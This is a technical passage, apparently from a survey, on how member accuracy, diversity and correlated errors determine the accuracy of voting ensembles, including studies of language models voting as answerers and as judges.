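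The way wrong votes are split among answers can change the result only when at most half of the votes are right. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, found that turning on a language model's reasoning mode makes its wrong answers agree more often, but also reduces the number of questions on which most of its answers are wrong.

On hard exam questions, a small language model is often in this range. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) compared a single answer with a vote of 64 answers for two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B, on 198 graduate-level science questions with four options. Voting lowered the chance of a right answer on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen and 65.7% for Llama. Average accuracy still rose, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama, because a minority of questions gained a lot.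 A competent ensemble, as Theisen and colleagues define it, votes correctly at least half the time, so neither set of 64 answers can be competent. Both votes still beat their average member, so competence is sufficient for that improvement but not necessary.

Votes among five answers from other small models can be won by thin margins. *When Self-Consistency Hurts* (2026) reports that in 80–90% of the votes that did harm, the winning answer had at most two of the five votes. The right answer was among the five but lost in 42–67% of the harmful votes, depending on the model and test.

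## How do member accuracy and diversity combine to set the ensemble's error?

When an ensemble averages numerical predictions, an exact formula gives its error in terms of its members' accuracy and diversity. Voting also has an exact formula, but it requires the correct labels, so most of the theory gives upper bounds on the vote's error instead. These bounds differ widely in their assumptions and in how close they come to the errors of real ensembles.

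### Averaged numbers: average error minus spread

Krogh and Vedelsby (1994), in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, derived the squared-error identity that the first section introduced. Let y be the true value, f one member's prediction and m the mean of all the members' predictions. Since y − f = (y − m) + (m − f), squaring both sides gives

(y − f)² = (y − m)² + (m − f)² + 2(y − m)(m − f).

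When one averages this over the members, the last term disappears, because distances from a mean always cancel out. The members' average squared error is therefore the ensemble's squared error plus the spread. Rearranged,

ensemble's squared error = members' average squared error − spread.

Here are three pairs of members when the true value is 10:

| Predictions | Mean | Average squared error | Spread | Ensemble's squared error |
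|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 and 13 | 10 | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| 12 and 18 | 15 | 34 | 9 | 25 |
| 11 and 11 | 11 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The first two pairs are equally diverse, but one has no ensemble error and the other has the largest of the three. The formula subtracts the spread, but the average error already includes it. For 12 and 18, the average error of 34 consists of 25 from the members' shared miss (their mean is 5 too high) and 9 from their spread, so subtracting the spread leaves 25. Pushing members further apart lowers the ensemble's error only if their average error rises by less than their spread.

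Anyone can measure the spread without knowing the true values, which Krogh and Vedelsby saw as a major advantage. But the spread alone can't distinguish the first pair from the second. Distinguishing them requires the average error, which can be measured only on cases with known answers.

The identity also holds for weighted averages whose weights sum to one, and their condition for the best weights yields a test of whether a poor member is worth including. Giving an extra member a small weight lowers the ensemble's error exactly when

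new member's squared error − its squared distance from the ensemble's prediction < ensemble's squared error,

with each quantity averaged over all cases. Suppose the ensemble predicts 12 when the truth is 10, so its squared error is 4. A newcomer that predicts 14 has a squared error of 16 and a squared distance of 4. The difference, 12, is more than 4, so the newcomer hurts. A newcomer that predicts 5 is less accurate, with a squared error of 25, but its squared distance is 49 and it helps by pulling the mean down. Krogh and Vedelsby note that a member can be so inaccurate, or so similar to the others, that its best weight is zero.

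Another experiment tested whether giving up some accuracy for diversity would help. Five small neural networks learned a simple function from 200 examples, with a different 40 withheld from each network. This made the networks less accurate but more diverse. The ensemble did about as well as when every network trained on all 200 examples. In other set-ups, withholding examples could make the ensemble better or worse.

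### Which kinds of error allow such a split?

Wood and colleagues generalise the identity by combining it with an older analysis of single models. Imagine training the same kind of model many times on fresh data. Its expected error has three parts: noise, which no model can avoid; bias, the distance between the typical model and the best possible prediction; and variance, the scatter of individual models around the typical one. For an ensemble, they prove that

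expected error = noise + average bias + average variance − diversity,

where diversity is the expected spread of the members around the ensemble's prediction and does not depend on the true answer.

The formula requires an error measure that splits into noise, bias and variance in this way. It also requires a matching combination rule, one that outputs the prediction with the lowest average loss relative to the members' predictions.

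| Error measure | Used for | Matching combination |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error | Numbers | Plain average |
| Poisson loss | Counts | Geometric mean |
| Cross-entropy | Predicted probabilities | Geometric mean, rescaled to sum to 1 |
| Classification error | Labels | No such split exists |

Suppose two members assign probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4 to the right answer to a yes/no question. The ensemble's probability is their rescaled geometric mean, about 0.71. The members' average cross-entropy is 0.51, and subtracting the diversity term of 0.17 gives the ensemble's cross-entropy, 0.34.

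Wood and colleagues prove that, for classification error, the gap between the average member's error and the ensemble's error depends on the right answers, whatever rule combines the members. The ensemble's error therefore cannot be split into the average member's error and a diversity term that does not depend on the right answers. Instead, they define the "diversity-effect" of a vote as the gap itself, which is negative when the vote does worse than the average member. This definition always works, but it only restates the gain from voting and does not predict it.

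They argue against maximising diversity because the other terms in the formula, average bias and average variance, also affect the ensemble's error. When they added more decision trees of a fixed depth to an ensemble that predicts house prices, average bias and variance stayed constant, and all the improvement came from diversity. When they kept ten trees and made them deeper, all three terms changed. They also compared ensembles of small neural networks (20 hidden units) with ensembles of larger ones (100 units) at reading handwritten digits. The small networks were considerably more diverse, but the larger ones had so much less bias and variance that their ensemble had the lower error.

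If all members come from the same training procedure, their diversity can't exceed their average variance. Averaging them can remove this variance but not an error they all tend to make.

### Votes: good and bad diversity

For votes, a split that uses the right answers is still possible. Brown and Kuncheva (2010), in *“Good” and “Bad” Diversity in Majority Vote Ensembles*, derive it with the same accounting as in the competence proof. Compared with the average member, a right vote saves the share of members that are wrong, and a wrong vote costs the share that are right. Averaging over all cases gives

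vote's error = average member's error − good diversity + bad diversity.

Good diversity is the share of all votes that are wrong but overruled, and bad diversity is the share that are right but overruled. Brown and Kuncheva work with two possible answers, but the same breakdown also holds for plurality votes among more than two.

The arrangements of three voters who each get six out of ten questions right now look like this:

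| Arrangement | Good diversity | Bad diversity | Vote's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 0.300 | 0 | 0.4 − 0.300 = 0.100 |
| A good one | 0.200 | 0 | 0.4 − 0.200 = 0.200 |
| Independent voters, on average | 0.144 | 0.096 | 0.4 − 0.144 + 0.096 = 0.352 |
| Three identical voters | 0 | 0 | 0.400 |
| Worst | 0 | 0.200 | 0.4 + 0.200 = 0.600 |

The second and last rows look identical in pairwise comparisons and have the same total diversity, 0.2. In one row, all of that diversity comes from mistakes that the majority corrects, and in the other, it all comes from right answers that the majority outvotes.

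The split also shows that a vote beats its best member only when good diversity minus bad diversity exceeds the best member's lead over the average accuracy. Members A, B and C from the first section cast 30 votes. The majority overruled five wrong votes and two right ones, for a net gain of 3/30 = 0.1. But A's accuracy of 0.9 is 0.2 above the average of 0.7, so the vote's accuracy is 0.1 below A's. Adding a weak member lowers the average, so the vote then needs more net good diversity to beat its best member.

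Brown and Kuncheva tested members that barely beat chance. The cases were points on a tilted checkerboard, and each member split the board with one random straight line and labelled the two sides in whichever way gave more than 50% accuracy. One pool held 2,000 such members, and another held the best 2,000 out of 8,000. Brown and Kuncheva drew ensembles of up to 1,001 members from each pool. Ensembles of unselected members had more of both good and bad diversity and improved more on their average member, but they still made more errors than ensembles of selected members.

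### Breiman's bound: margin and correlation

Splitting a vote's error exactly requires knowing how the members voted on each case and what the right answers were. In *Random Forests*, Breiman (2001) instead derived an upper limit on the error from two averages. The first, s, is the average margin over all cases, which Breiman calls the strength of the members. A case's margin is the share of votes for the right answer minus the share for the most popular wrong one, so the vote fails when the margin is negative. The second is the average correlation between members, which is the correlation between their errors when there are two possible answers.

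The proof has two steps. By Chebyshev's inequality, a standard result, the probability that the margin falls as far as s below its average is at most its variance divided by s². In a large forest, the variance is at most the correlation times (1 − s²). Together,

vote's error ≤ correlation × (1 − s²) / s².

The proof assumes only that s is positive and that the forest is large. With two possible answers, s is twice the average accuracy minus 1:

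| Average accuracy | s | Upper limit on the vote's error | Correlation needed for a limit below 100% | Correlation needed for a limit below the average member's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.1 | 99 × correlation | under 0.010 | under 0.005 |
| 60% | 0.2 | 24 × correlation | under 0.042 | under 0.017 |
| 75% | 0.5 | 3 × correlation | under 0.33 | under 0.083 |
| 90% | 0.8 | 0.56 × correlation | any | under 0.18 |

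For members that are right 60% of the time, the bound is uninformative unless their errors are almost uncorrelated, and even then it is very loose. At a correlation of 0.04 it allows an error of 96%, but if the margin followed a bell curve across cases with the same average and variance, the vote would be wrong on only about 15% of them. The C-bound, which is tighter, divides the variance by the variance plus s² and limits the error to 49% at the same correlation.

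Breiman expected his bound to be loose and used it as a guide. He recommended making the ratio of correlation to s² as small as possible, where s is the average margin. Halving s raises this ratio as much as quadrupling the correlation does.

His experiments show that tree accuracy alone does not set a forest's error. He compared single trees with forests of 100 on two tasks, each with two possible answers. On an artificial data set called threenorm, single trees had an average error of 38.4% and the forest had 17.5%. On medical records of diabetes, single trees had a lower error, 33.1%, but the forest had a higher one, 24.2%. Some of the difference may come from the diabetes records, which might not allow a much lower error with any method.

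The two figures in the bound cannot vary independently. Li, Paffenroth and Berthiaume (2021), in *Neural Network Ensembles*, show that the members' average correlation with the truth sets a minimum for the average correlation between their answers. For example, if a set of yes/no questions has equal numbers of each correct answer and members do equally well on both, the answers of 90% accurate members in a large ensemble must have an average correlation of at least 0.64. For 60% accurate members, the minimum is 0.04. Even independent errors produce the 0.64 correlation, because it is measured between answers rather than errors. Accurate members must give similar answers because their answers are usually correct, so selecting members for very different answers favours poor ones.

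### Disagreement relative to error

Theisen and colleagues connect the ensemble improvement rate, the share of the average member's error that voting removes, to the disagreement-error ratio. This is the average disagreement between two members divided by their average error rate. Both members are random draws, so in a small ensemble the same member can come up twice. For a competent ensemble and K possible answers, they prove that

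ratio ≥ improvement rate ≥ (2(K − 1)/K) × ratio − (3K − 4)/K.

The upper limit holds even without competence. Whenever the vote is right and a member is wrong, the two disagree, and members disagree with the vote no more often, on average, than they disagree with one another. The vote's accuracy can therefore exceed the average member's by at most the average rate of disagreement between members. If that rate is 4%, voting can gain at most four percentage points over the average member or the best one.

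The lower limit on the vote's relative improvement over the average member follows from two bounds. If the ensemble is competent, the vote's error is at most twice the double fault rate. The double fault rate is at most 2(K − 1)/K times the difference between the average error and half the disagreement, where K is the number of possible answers. With two possible answers, that factor is 1, and the lower limit becomes the ratio of disagreement to average error, minus 1. The ratio is then above 1 exactly when a second member is wrong less than half of the time that the first is wrong.

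The limits are loose. For a large group of independent voters with accuracy 0.6, the disagreement is 0.48 and the ratio is 0.48/0.4 = 1.2. The theorem guarantees that voting removes at least 20% of the error, but it actually removes practically all of it. With ten possible answers, the lower limit is below zero until the ratio exceeds about 1.44. The neural networks that Theisen and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, had ratios of roughly 0.8 to 1.2, so their lower limit was below zero, yet voting still removed about 20% to 40% of their error.

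Theisen and colleagues also checked whether the improvement rate rises linearly with the ratio. For eight pairings of model type and data set, they varied model size and plotted one quantity against the other. The linear correlation was at least 0.96 in six pairings and about 0.8 in the other two, both on thyroid disease records. Some of this correlation may arise because both quantities are divided by the average error. The fitted lines also differed from the predicted ones and from one another. Random forests and another type of classifier followed clearly different lines on the same data, so a line fitted to one kind of member can't predict the gain of another.

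### A sharper limit for neural networks

Kim, Theisen and colleagues (2024), in *How many classifiers do we need?*, tightened the limit by measuring what competence only bounds. They define an ensemble's polarization as

share of cases on which more than half of the members are wrong / double fault rate.

If ties never occur, or a fixed rule breaks them, the vote's error is at most the polarization times the double fault rate. Polarization can't exceed 4, because whenever more than half of the members are wrong, two random draws are both wrong at least a quarter of the time. Competent ensembles have a polarization of at most 2. The large ensemble from the previous section, with a member accuracy of 0.9 on half of the cases and 0.3 on the rest, also has a polarization of 2 even though it is not competent, because its double fault rate is 0.25 and its vote fails on half of the cases.

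Computing the exact polarization requires knowing how often the majority is wrong, so a bound that uses it is nearly circular. The bound becomes useful if polarization can be predicted. Kim and colleagues conjecture that polarization stays below 4/3 for independently trained neural networks that interpolate, or fit their training data without error. In their experiments with several network designs and image data sets, all but one of the interpolating ensembles were below 4/3. Their theorem limits polarization to the larger of 4/3 and a second term that can be higher, so it does not prove the conjecture.

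Suppose members are wrong on 10% of yes/no questions on average. The limits on a large ensemble's error then depend on how often two members disagree:

| Assumption | Vote's error if members disagree on 12% | Vote's error if members disagree on 6% |
|---|---|---|
| Breiman's bound (positive average margin) | at most 19% | at most 38% |
| None | at most 16% | at most 20% |
| Competence | at most 8% | at most 10% |
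| Polarization of at most 4/3 | at most 5.3% | at most 9.3% |
| None | at least 0% | at least 4% |

In this case, only competence and low polarization guarantee that the vote does no worse than the average member. At the lower level of disagreement, competence guarantees only that the vote at least matches the average member.

Kim and colleagues also used their limit to estimate the error of larger voting ensembles, with up to 20 members in one case. To do this, they trained three networks, measured their average error, their disagreement and how often two wrong members chose different wrong answers, and set the polarization to 4/3. The estimates came very close to the actual errors on five image tests, while the older bounds were far above even the average member's error.

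Each test used networks of a single design, so the method is untested on mixtures of strong and weak models. The 4/3 figure is also least reliable for poor members, since Kim and colleagues report that polarization often exceeds it when models underfit or perform badly.

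## What happens when members make the same mistakes?

In Condorcet's theorem, extra voters help because each is right or wrong independently of the others. A member that always makes the same mistakes as another adds no new information to the vote. Most real ensembles fall between these extremes, and a formula converts the correlation between their members' errors into an equivalent number of independent voters.

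### The effective number of voters

Take n members who are each right with probability p, and let r be the error correlation between any two of them. Score a vote 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. One vote then has variance p(1 − p), and any two votes have covariance r × p(1 − p). The share of right votes is the average of the n scores, so its variance is the sum of n variances and n(n − 1) covariances, divided by n²:

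variance of the share of right votes = p(1 − p) × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n.

For m independent voters the variance is p(1 − p)/m. The two are equal when

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r),

which is the effective number of voters. As n grows, it approaches 1/r and never exceeds it.

| Error correlation | 10 members | 100 members | 1,000 members | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 8.5 | 33.6 | 47.7 | 50 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 | 10 |
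| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |

This limit affects weak members most because they need many votes to reach high accuracy. It takes about 40 independent voters with accuracy 0.6 to match one with accuracy 0.9. If voters at 0.6 have an error correlation of 0.1, any number of them is equivalent to at most ten independent ones. Under a common model of shared errors (worked out below), the accuracy of their majority vote never exceeds about 0.74. To match the voter at 0.9 under that model, they would need an error correlation below about 0.025.

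The limit of 1/r also assumes that r stays the same as the group grows. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, note that the effective number can keep growing if the correlation falls with group size. They tested teams of up to 30 copies of one small language model. On hard arithmetic word problems, 30 copies that read and discussed one another's answers gave the equivalent of about 1.8 different answers, while 30 copies that only reconsidered their own answers gave about 6. That count includes variety among wrong answers. When they calculated the effective number from which copies were right and wrong, it hit a fixed ceiling in every condition on these problems. Of the changes they tried, only mixing models from different developers raised the ceiling.

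### Correlation does not always set a floor

The effective number of voters describes how much the share of correct votes varies from case to case. It does not determine how often that share falls below one half and the majority vote is therefore wrong.

A very large vote fails wherever each member is more likely wrong than right, as it did on the hard half of cases for the members with accuracies of 0.9 and 0.3. Aksu proves that this also holds for members with shared errors, provided they err independently apart from the influence of what they have in common, such as training data. As members are added, the vote's error approaches the share of cases on which shared conditions push each member's probability of being right below one half. The error correlation instead measures how much that probability varies across cases, and equals its variance divided by p(1 − p).

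The following ensembles all have an average accuracy of 0.6 and an error correlation of 0.1:

| How often members are right | Accuracy of a very large vote |
|---|---|
| 90% on 4/19 of the cases, 52% on the rest | 100% |
| Never on 1/16 of the cases, 64% on the rest | 94% |
| Varying smoothly, as in the bell-curve model | 74% |
| 80% on 3/8 of the cases, 48% on the rest | 37.5% |

In the first ensemble, correlation only slows the gain in accuracy from adding members, although the vote needs about 800 members to reach 90%. In the second, the vote gets the cases on which every member fails wrong and eventually gets all the others right, and it reaches 90% with fewer than 40 members. In the last, members are slightly worse than a coin toss on most cases, so the vote of a large ensemble is much less accurate than a single member.

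The 74% comes from a model that Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, use for language models answering yes/no questions. Each member gets a hidden score on each case,

score = √ρ × U + √(1 − ρ) × ξ,

where U is a random number that all members share, ξ is a random number of the member's own, and both follow the standard bell curve. The member is wrong when its score falls below a cut-off, which the model sets to match the member's accuracy α. A low U stands for a case that is hard for everyone. When U is low enough, each member is more likely wrong than right, and a very large group fails. This happens with probability

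error floor = Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α) / √ρ),

where Φ(x) is the chance that a bell-curve number falls below x, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. Turkmen and colleagues prove that even the best possible rule for combining the answers can't get below this floor in their model, where all members are equally accurate and equally correlated.

The ρ in this formula is the correlation between hidden scores, which is higher than the correlation between right and wrong answers. For members at 0.6, an error correlation of 0.1 corresponds to a ρ of about 0.16. Since Φ⁻¹(0.4) is −0.253 and √0.16 is 0.4, the floor is Φ(−0.63), or about 0.26. The next table shows the highest accuracy a group can reach for other values:

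| Accuracy of each member | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 71% | 64% | 61% |
| 70% | 88% | 77% | 72% |
| 80% | 97% | 88% | 83% |
| 90% | 99.8% | 97% | 92% |

Low correlation can make up for lower accuracy. Members at 70% with ρ = 0.2 reach the same 88% as members at 80% with ρ = 0.5. But the correlation needed drops quickly as members get weaker, because the floor depends on Φ⁻¹(α) divided by the square root of ρ. If Φ⁻¹(α) halves, ρ must be four times lower to keep the same floor, much as in Breiman's ratio. Members at 60% would need a ρ of about 0.02 to match members at 90% with ρ = 0.5.

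The exact shape of the curve matters less than whether it is smooth. Zhang (2026), in *Unanimously Bullish*, lets the members' shared probability follow a beta distribution, another standard curve for quantities between 0 and 1. A very large group at 0.6 with an error correlation of 0.1 again reaches about 0.74. For a majority of three, Zhang derives the accuracy

p(p + r(1 − p))(3 − 2p + r(2p − 1)) / (1 + r).

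At p = 0.6 this gives Condorcet's 0.648 when r is 0, 0.635 when r is 0.1 and 0.608 when r is 0.5.

### How much language models' errors overlap

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, made the largest comparison of this kind, using answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. For each pair of models, they counted how often the two chose the same wrong option on questions that both got wrong.

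| | Helm | HuggingFace |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 71 | 349 |
| Questions | 14,042 | 12,032 |
| Same wrong answer, average pair | 60% | 42% |
| Same wrong answer if both picked wrong options at random | 33% | 13% |

The random baseline can make models look more alike than they are. Some wrong options are more tempting than others, so two models with nothing else in common could still choose the same wrong answer more often than the baseline. The reason they agree doesn't affect the vote, since a wrong answer wins if most members choose it.

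In a regression on HuggingFace models, the rate at which two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong was about 7 percentage points higher if they shared a developer and about 8 points higher if they shared a base architecture. After accounting for these factors, the rate was also about 5 points higher when both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average. On Helm, the same difference in accuracy added 13.5 points, while sharing a developer added only 2. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 chose the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions both missed, although the researchers knew of no public link between them.

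Overlapping errors also distort grading. Kim, Garg and colleagues used one model's answers as the answer key for the others. This inflated the scores of models less accurate than the grader, because the grader had made many of the same mistakes.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much similar errors weaken a vote among nine language models from seven developers. The models read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli counted a judgement as right if it matched the majority of 100 human annotators. The average error correlation between models was 0.391, so the nine were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent voters. Adding more models with that correlation could never raise this above about 2.6, and the first five already gave 1.96.

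The panel's accuracy fits this count. The average judge was right 67.5% of the time, and three independent judges of that quality would be right about 75% of the time. The panel scored 72.0%. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced less than one such item. Kohli repeated the measurement on three other tasks, and simulated what the same judges would have scored if they had erred independently:

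| Task | Effective number of voters | Panel | Best judge | Independent judges (simulated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs (MNLI) | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| Sentence pairs (SNLI) | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| Choosing the likelier hypothesis (AlphaNLI) | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| Choosing the better chatbot reply (RewardBench) | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

Kohli picked the best judge with hindsight, which slightly overstates its accuracy, but its lead on the last three tasks is too large to be explained by this alone. Weighting the judges by accuracy barely helped. Rewording the prompt made almost no difference to the effective number, and asking the judges to reason step by step lowered it to 1.94.

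Part of the overlap may come from ambiguous items, where the human majority doesn't really establish a correct answer. But the nine judges were still worth only 2.67 voters on the 179 items where at least 80% of the annotators agreed. By the same measure, ten human annotators were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 voters, depending on the task.

Choosing models from different companies helped little. Pairs from the same company had an average error correlation only about 0.05 higher than other pairs, and the most correlated pair was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. Dropping Gemini raised the panel's accuracy by 1.3 percentage points, even though Gemini was about as accurate as the average judge. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each company, the effective number fell to 1.93. Seven judges with the original correlation would have had an effective number of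 2.09, so the stronger judges must have been more correlated, at about 0.44 on average.

Zhang found an extreme case in daily buy and sell calls that Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek made on 24 large US-listed stocks in 2026. The models' errors had a correlation of 0.96, which made the three equivalent to 1.03 independent voters. Their majority vote was right 59.9% of the time, compared with 60.1% for the average model. They recommended buying in almost every case, so they were usually right or wrong together, depending on whether the price rose. The sample is small, with 177 joint calls from a single market.

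### Weak members overlap less but fail more often

Accurate models with highly correlated errors can still fail together less often than weaker models with independent errors. Two members with accuracy 0.9 and an error correlation of 0.6 are both wrong on 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.09 = 6.4% of cases, while two independent members with accuracy 0.6 are both wrong on 0.4 × 0.4 = 16%. The accurate pair shares a larger proportion of its errors, but it makes far fewer errors overall. Comparing correlations alone can therefore make weaker models look like the better source of diversity, because correlation doesn't account for how often each model is wrong.

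In large groups too, accurate members that all make the same mistakes can beat weaker members whose mistakes are only weakly correlated. The vote of an unlimited number of identical members with accuracy 0.9 would be wrong in 10% of cases. In the bell-curve model, the vote of an unlimited number of members with accuracy 0.6 and an error correlation of only 0.1 would be wrong in 26%.

Turkmen and colleagues turned 4,183 medical exam questions into 8,366 yes/no questions and built ensembles from twelve language models, adding one member at a time. One selection rule rewarded each candidate for being informative and penalised it for giving the same answers as the members already chosen. The penalty applied whether the models agreed because they were both right or because they were both wrong, so it counted against good models. After starting with the most accurate model, at 83.1%, the rule picked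 three models that were between 66% and 71% accurate. The error of the ensembles it produced levelled off at around 17.3%.

A second rule measured how much a candidate's answers would add to the information the ensemble already gave about the right answer. It first added another strong model, with 82.2% accuracy, and then other developers' models with 77.4%, 76.3% and 72.9%. Instead of taking a plain vote, Turkmen and colleagues looked up which answer had most often been right for each pattern of votes. Even with this method, the five members chosen by the rule had an error of 16.3%, only 0.7 percentage points below the 17.0% for the five most accurate models.

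### The co-failure ceiling

A better rule than voting might find the right answer even when only one member has it. But any rule that outputs one of its members' answers fails when every member is wrong, so its accuracy can't exceed the oracle's, which is one minus the co-failure rate. Its gain over the best member therefore can't exceed the best member's error rate minus the co-failure rate. This limit doesn't apply to a model that reads the members' answers and writes a new one.

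Chen proves that no pairwise statistic can reveal the co-failure rate. The proof uses three members who are each wrong half of the time. With four questions, it comes down to these two arrangements:

| Question | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Ceiling | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is wrong, first arrangement | nobody | A and B | A and C | B and C | 100% | 25% |
| Who is wrong, second arrangement | everybody | A | B | C | 75% | 75% |

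In both arrangements every member is wrong on two questions and every pair is wrong together on one, so the error correlation is zero. In one ensemble the members are never all wrong on the same question, while in the other they are all wrong on a quarter of the questions. The first ensemble has the higher ceiling but a much less accurate vote, so the ceiling is a poor predictor of how well a vote performs.

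Chen then measured co-failure among language models available in June 2026, from small open models up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. The largest pool had 67 models from 21 developers, excluding versions dedicated to long reasoning.

| Test | Models | Questions | All models wrong | Co-failure rate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (MATH-500) | 67 | 330 | 17 | 5.2% (3.0–8.1%) |
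| Harder competition mathematics | 67 | 298 | 13 | 4.4% (2.3–7.3%) |
| Programming contests | 18 | 63 | 5 | 7.9% (2.6–17.6%) |
| Graduate science, multiple choice (GPQA) | 52 | 130 | 0 | 0% (up to 3%) |

On the first mathematics test, the best model scored 83.6% and the oracle 94.8%. No rule for choosing among the 67 answers could have gained more than 11.2 percentage points over the best model. The counts behind these rates are small, so the intervals are wide. A few bad questions could also distort the rates, because a question whose listed answer is wrong looks the same as one that every model gets wrong. For the programming test, Chen guarded against this by keeping only problems whose published solution passed the tests.

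The bell-curve model underestimates how often all members fail together. Fitted to the pairwise figures on the first mathematics test, with an average ρ of 0.78, it predicts a co-failure rate of 2.1%, or about 7 questions, when the actual number was 17. Using the separate correlation of every pair raises the prediction only to 2.3%. Chen attributes the gap to questions that every model gets wrong, like the cases that no member ever got right in the earlier example. In a bell-curve model, the chance that all members fail shrinks towards zero as members join, but if every model gets the same 5% of questions wrong, the chance never falls below 5%.

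The mismatch should therefore grow with the size of the pool, and it did. The statistical model was accurate for pairs, as it must be. In larger random subsets of the pool, the ratio of the true rate to the predicted rate rose steadily, reaching about 2.5 at 67 models. This may be why Turkmen and colleagues, with only twelve models, found that the same statistical model fit their data well. The measured gap also depends on using the right correlation. Chen first used the ordinary error correlation of 0.53 in place of ρ, which wrongly gave a 32-fold gap.

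### Multiple choice hides shared failures

GPQA is a hard test, yet there was no question that all 52 models got wrong. To find out why, Chen removed the answer options and had 18 models write their own answers to the same questions. Every model gave a gradable answer to the same 79 questions, and on 10 of these, all 18 models were wrong, a co-failure rate of 12.7% (95% interval 6.2–22.0%). With options, the rate was about zero. Among the models that took both versions, average accuracy fell from 66% with options to 51% without, and the best model's accuracy fell from 91% to 77%.

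Five language models graded the written answers by majority vote, and Kohli's results are a reason not to treat them as independent. The count rises to 19 if every grader must approve an answer and falls to 3 if one approval is enough. The 51 questions left out, on which at least one model ran out of space or refused to answer, were harder on average, so the true rate is probably higher than 12.7%.

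Guessing explains at least part of the difference, because 18 independent guessers would almost never all miss a four-option question. As in the Colombian law test, the oracle's score on the multiple-choice version may therefore include lucky guesses, which no rule can reliably identify.

Adding a member, however weak, can never raise the co-failure rate, so it can never lower the ceiling. On four-option questions, a member that guesses at random will on average be right on a quarter of those that all the others get wrong. Each new guesser therefore raises the ceiling while adding only noise to the vote.

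## Do diversity measures predict which ensembles will gain?

The co-failure ceiling is a poor guide to choosing members, so a common alternative is to compute a diversity measure from the candidates' past answers and pick the combination that scores highest. This helps only if the score predicts which combinations gain from voting.

### Ten measures, four experiments

Kuncheva and Whitaker compared ten diversity measures. Four are averages over pairs of members: disagreement, double fault, error correlation and the Q statistic, which is (ad − bc)/(ad + bc) in the notation of the four-cell table. The other six describe the whole ensemble at once. For example, coincident failure diversity is highest when no two members fail on the same case.

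Some of the ten measures differ only in form. The Kohavi-Wolpert variance equals disagreement times (L − 1)/(2L), where L is the number of members, so the two rank ensembles of the same size identically. The entropy measure is highest when votes split as evenly as possible between right and wrong, whichever side wins. An ensemble of three therefore gets the top score whether two members are always right and one always wrong, or the reverse, though its majority vote is always right in the first case and always wrong in the second.

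Kuncheva and Whitaker then checked how closely the measures tracked the benefit of voting. The table gives rank correlations, ignoring their sign. A value of 1 means that a measure orders the ensembles perfectly by that benefit, and 0 means no consistent relation.

| Ensembles | Compared with | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated votes, with equal accuracy and equal dependence between all pairs | Gain over the best member | 0.94 to 0.99 |
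| All 563 ways for three members to get 18 of 30 cases right | Gain over the best member | 0.51 to 0.74 |
| 14,700 trios of classifiers for breast tumours | Gain over the best member | 0.17 to 0.38 |
| Nine-member ensembles on speech sounds and artificial shapes | Ensemble accuracy | 0.08 to 0.30 (averages) |

The relation between diversity and gain weakens as the ensembles become more realistic. The simulation made every pair of members equally dependent, and dropping that condition lowered the correlations from nearly 1 to about 0.5 for most measures. With the tumour data, accuracy varied between members too, and the gains were small. Contrary to expectation, trios with higher double fault, meaning that their members failed together more often, gained slightly more. One possible reason is that less accurate trios have more errors for a vote to remove.

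The last experiment included random straight-line rules that were weak in roughly the boosting sense. Kuncheva and Whitaker kept a rule only if it did better on the training data than always naming the most common class. The average correlations were the lowest of all, at 0.11 and 0.08, even though diversity should matter most for such members. Kuncheva and Whitaker concluded that aiming for diverse members is sound but that nobody had yet found a useful way to measure diversity. They left open whether ensembles built by boosting would show a stronger relation.

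### Why maximising a measure need not lower the error

Tang, Suganthan and Yao (2006), in *An analysis of diversity measures*, explain the weak results with algebra. If l of the L members are wrong on a case, l(L − l) pairs disagree on it. The members' average accuracy fixes the total of l over all cases, so at a given accuracy, disagreement depends only on the sum of l². Disagreement is highest when the same number of members fail on every case, because that makes the sum as small as possible. Tang and colleagues call this the uniformity condition and show that five other measures, including double fault, reach their best value under it too.

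If members are right 60% of the time and exactly 40% of them fail on each yes/no question, the vote is perfect. Real ensembles rarely get there, and along the way a more diverse ensemble can have a worse vote. Here are two ways for three members to each get six of ten questions right:

| Questions with 0, 1, 2 and 3 members wrong | Sum of l² | Disagreement | Double fault | Vote's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
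| 4, 3, 0, 3 | 30 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| 4, 0, 6, 0 | 24 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

Both measures rate the second ensemble better, although its majority vote is much less accurate. A question that all three members get wrong adds 9 to the sum of squares, and one that two get wrong adds only 4, but the majority vote is wrong in both cases. When members are usually wrong, meeting the uniformity condition makes the majority wrong on every question.

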